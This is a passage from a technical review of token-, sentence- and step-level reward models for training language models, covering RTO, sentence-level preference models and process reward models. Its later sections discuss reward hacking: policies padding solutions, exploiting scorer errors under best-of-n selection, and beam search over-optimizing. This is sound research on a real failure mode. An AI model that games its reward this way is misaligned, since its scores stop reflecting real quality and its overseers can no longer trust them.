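| RTO's rewards, all on the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO's rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, paid token by token (RTO) | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Token by token, with the response reward as the total | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three middle rows use the same total reward and differ only in when it arrives. Earlier rewards gave better results on both sets. For the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the DPO scores from the last token's reward, so that the scores redistributed the response reward without changing its total. This did about as well as RTO, and they conclude that the DPO scores help mainly by redistributing the reward. Standard PPO isn't an exact control for the last row, because it used a larger model to score whole responses.

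All of this evidence about the token scores comes from the policies trained with them, and none of it compares the scores with human judgements of the tokens. Redistributing a response's score among its tokens without changing the total also leaves the best response unchanged, so we can't infer from a policy's success whether the credit went to the right tokens.

### Why useful rewards can misstate quality

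Rewards based on changes in a solution's chance of success can speed up learning even when they measure correctness poorly. Suppose a solution begins by choosing one of two valid methods. Method A leads to an error in the last step 50% of the time and method B 40% of the time, and an error lowers the score by 1 point. If the only reward comes at the end, each method needs about 200 attempts before the difference between them reaches twice its standard error.

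The reward can instead be redistributed by prospects, scoring each step by how much it changes the expected total. If the policy uses both methods equally, the expected loss is 0.45 points. Choosing A lowers the expected total by 0.05 and choosing B raises it by 0.05, so the policy learns which method is better as soon as it has tried both. But A is penalized even though it was a valid choice. After A, an error in the last step loses only 0.5, and a last step without an error earns 0.5 for avoiding a likely mistake. These scores are a worse record of which steps were wrong than the original reward.

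The speed-up requires an algorithm that gives more weight to rewards soon after a choice, as engineers often set PPO to do. If the algorithm adds up all later rewards equally, the redistribution cancels out except for a constant at each point, and the noise from the last step remains. However, this weighting may also lead the algorithm to act on a misleading early score before the correction arrives.

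The prospects also have to be known first, and in RTO they come from a DPO model that has already learned from the preferences. The PPO stage can therefore need less data even if the token scores contain no evidence about correctness that the preferences lacked.

### Sentence scores learned from preferences

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, choose sentences as their items because a single token often means little by itself. Their model gives a running score $R_i$ to the response up to the end of sentence $i$. A sentence's score is the increase it causes, and the response's score is a weighted sum of these increases:

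$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(R_i-R_{i-1}).$$

Training fits this sum to preferences between responses, again from UltraFeedback. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the weights are equal, the intermediate running scores cancel, leaving an ordinary response-level model. They therefore use attention to learn the weights.

Unequal weights only weakly determine how much credit each sentence gets. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, raising the first running score by 1 adds a point to the first sentence and takes one from the second, but changes the total by only −0.1. Other changes to the running scores or the weights could cancel even that difference.

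On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses, the sentence-level model averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a response-level model and 76.4% for a token-level one. Qiu and colleagues then used each model's rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. An AI judge preferred the Llama model trained on sentence rewards to the one trained on response rewards 58.5% of the time. After adjustment for length, this fell to 51.4%, which differs from 50% by less than the sampling error for 805 prompts.

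Redistributing a response's reward across its sentences can also hurt training. Qiu and colleagues tested a variant that used the ordinary response-level model to score the response after each sentence, then took each change in score as that sentence's reward. These rewards add up to the original response reward, apart from a constant for each question. The judge preferred their own method to this variant 76.5% of the time, a much larger margin than that method had over plain response rewards. They attribute the poor result to the model's errors on unfinished responses, since it was trained on complete ones. Training can therefore reveal bad item scores, although a good result doesn't prove the scores are right.

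Two other variants had a similar problem that was not visible in their accuracy on whole responses. One averaged the increases between running scores, and the other averaged scores that the model gave directly at the end of each sentence. Both were right on about 78% of RewardBench, but the policies trained with them won only 24.8% and 40.1% of comparisons with the full method.

Qiu and colleagues show one example of the sentence scores themselves, for a reply to a student who is thinking of leaving college. Their model gives low scores to an unhelpful complaint and higher scores to practical suggestions. Researchers could test whether this holds in general by having people rate each sentence separately, much as held-back labels were used to test the sentence scores learned from Yelp reviews.

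### When a policy exploits the scores

A scorer may be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail when a search or training algorithm favors the answers with the highest scores. Suppose it gives an undeserved top score to 2% of wrong solutions. The chance that at least one wrong solution gets such a score is 15% among 8 wrong solutions and 73% among 64. These mistakes would barely affect an average over ordinary solutions, but selecting for high scores favors them.

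Jia and colleagues report a mild example. On solutions from the weakest language model, the scorer based on log-likelihood ratios chose a right answer less often from 64 candidates (17.6%) than from 8 (19.0%). On the same candidates, LCA's success rate rose from 25.0% with 8 to 35.4% with 64.

A wider search with a DPO model caused a clearer failure. Rafailov and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step. Keeping five raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, where a win means that GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the reference summary. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they interpreted as a sign of over-optimization.

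The rule for combining step scores affects what a policy can exploit during training. The table compares a short, sound solution with a faulty one and a padded version of the sound one. Each sound step scores 0.9, the faulty step scores 0.1, and each padding step, such as a restatement of the question, scores 0.95.

| Rule | Four sound steps | Six sound steps and a faulty one | Four sound steps and ten of padding |
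|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The sum ranks the faulty solution above the short sound one, and the padded solution above both. The mean ranks the faulty solution below the sound one but still rewards padding. The product penalises every extra step that scores below 1, including necessary ones.

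In reinforcement learning with process reward models, a policy can raise its reward without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute this to summing the step scores. They propose valuing each step by the minimum of the scores from that step on, so that adding high-scoring steps can't make up for a bad one.

The minimum still doesn't credit each step for its own quality. If five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, their values become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the two sound steps before the mistake share its penalty. Training could also favour solutions that skip parts of the argument, because leaving steps out could raise the minimum. If the scorer wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, a sound solution of 5 steps has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and a sound solution of 30 steps has a 60% chance.

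How well a scorer generalises also depends on how it computes its rewards. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) found that rewards based on log-likelihood ratios generalise worse than those from a model with a separate scoring output. This is a particular concern for the token rewards above, which are such ratios. As a policy trains, it moves towards wordings that were rare in the preference data, and a ratio learned from one wording may not carry over to another with the same meaning.

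The LCA and TIPS results on selection don't test for this, because the solutions came from fixed language models that had not been trained against the scorers. Jia and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with LCA to future work and warn of reward hacking. They suggest retraining the scorer as the policy changes, which would take little compute without rollouts.

Retraining on final answers would correct an exploit that leads to wrong answers, but not padding or invalid shortcuts in solutions with right answers. Each new round of training might therefore require a new sample of human step labels to set LCA's temperature, which outcome labels can't do, and to check whether the scores still locate errors in the policy's new solutions.
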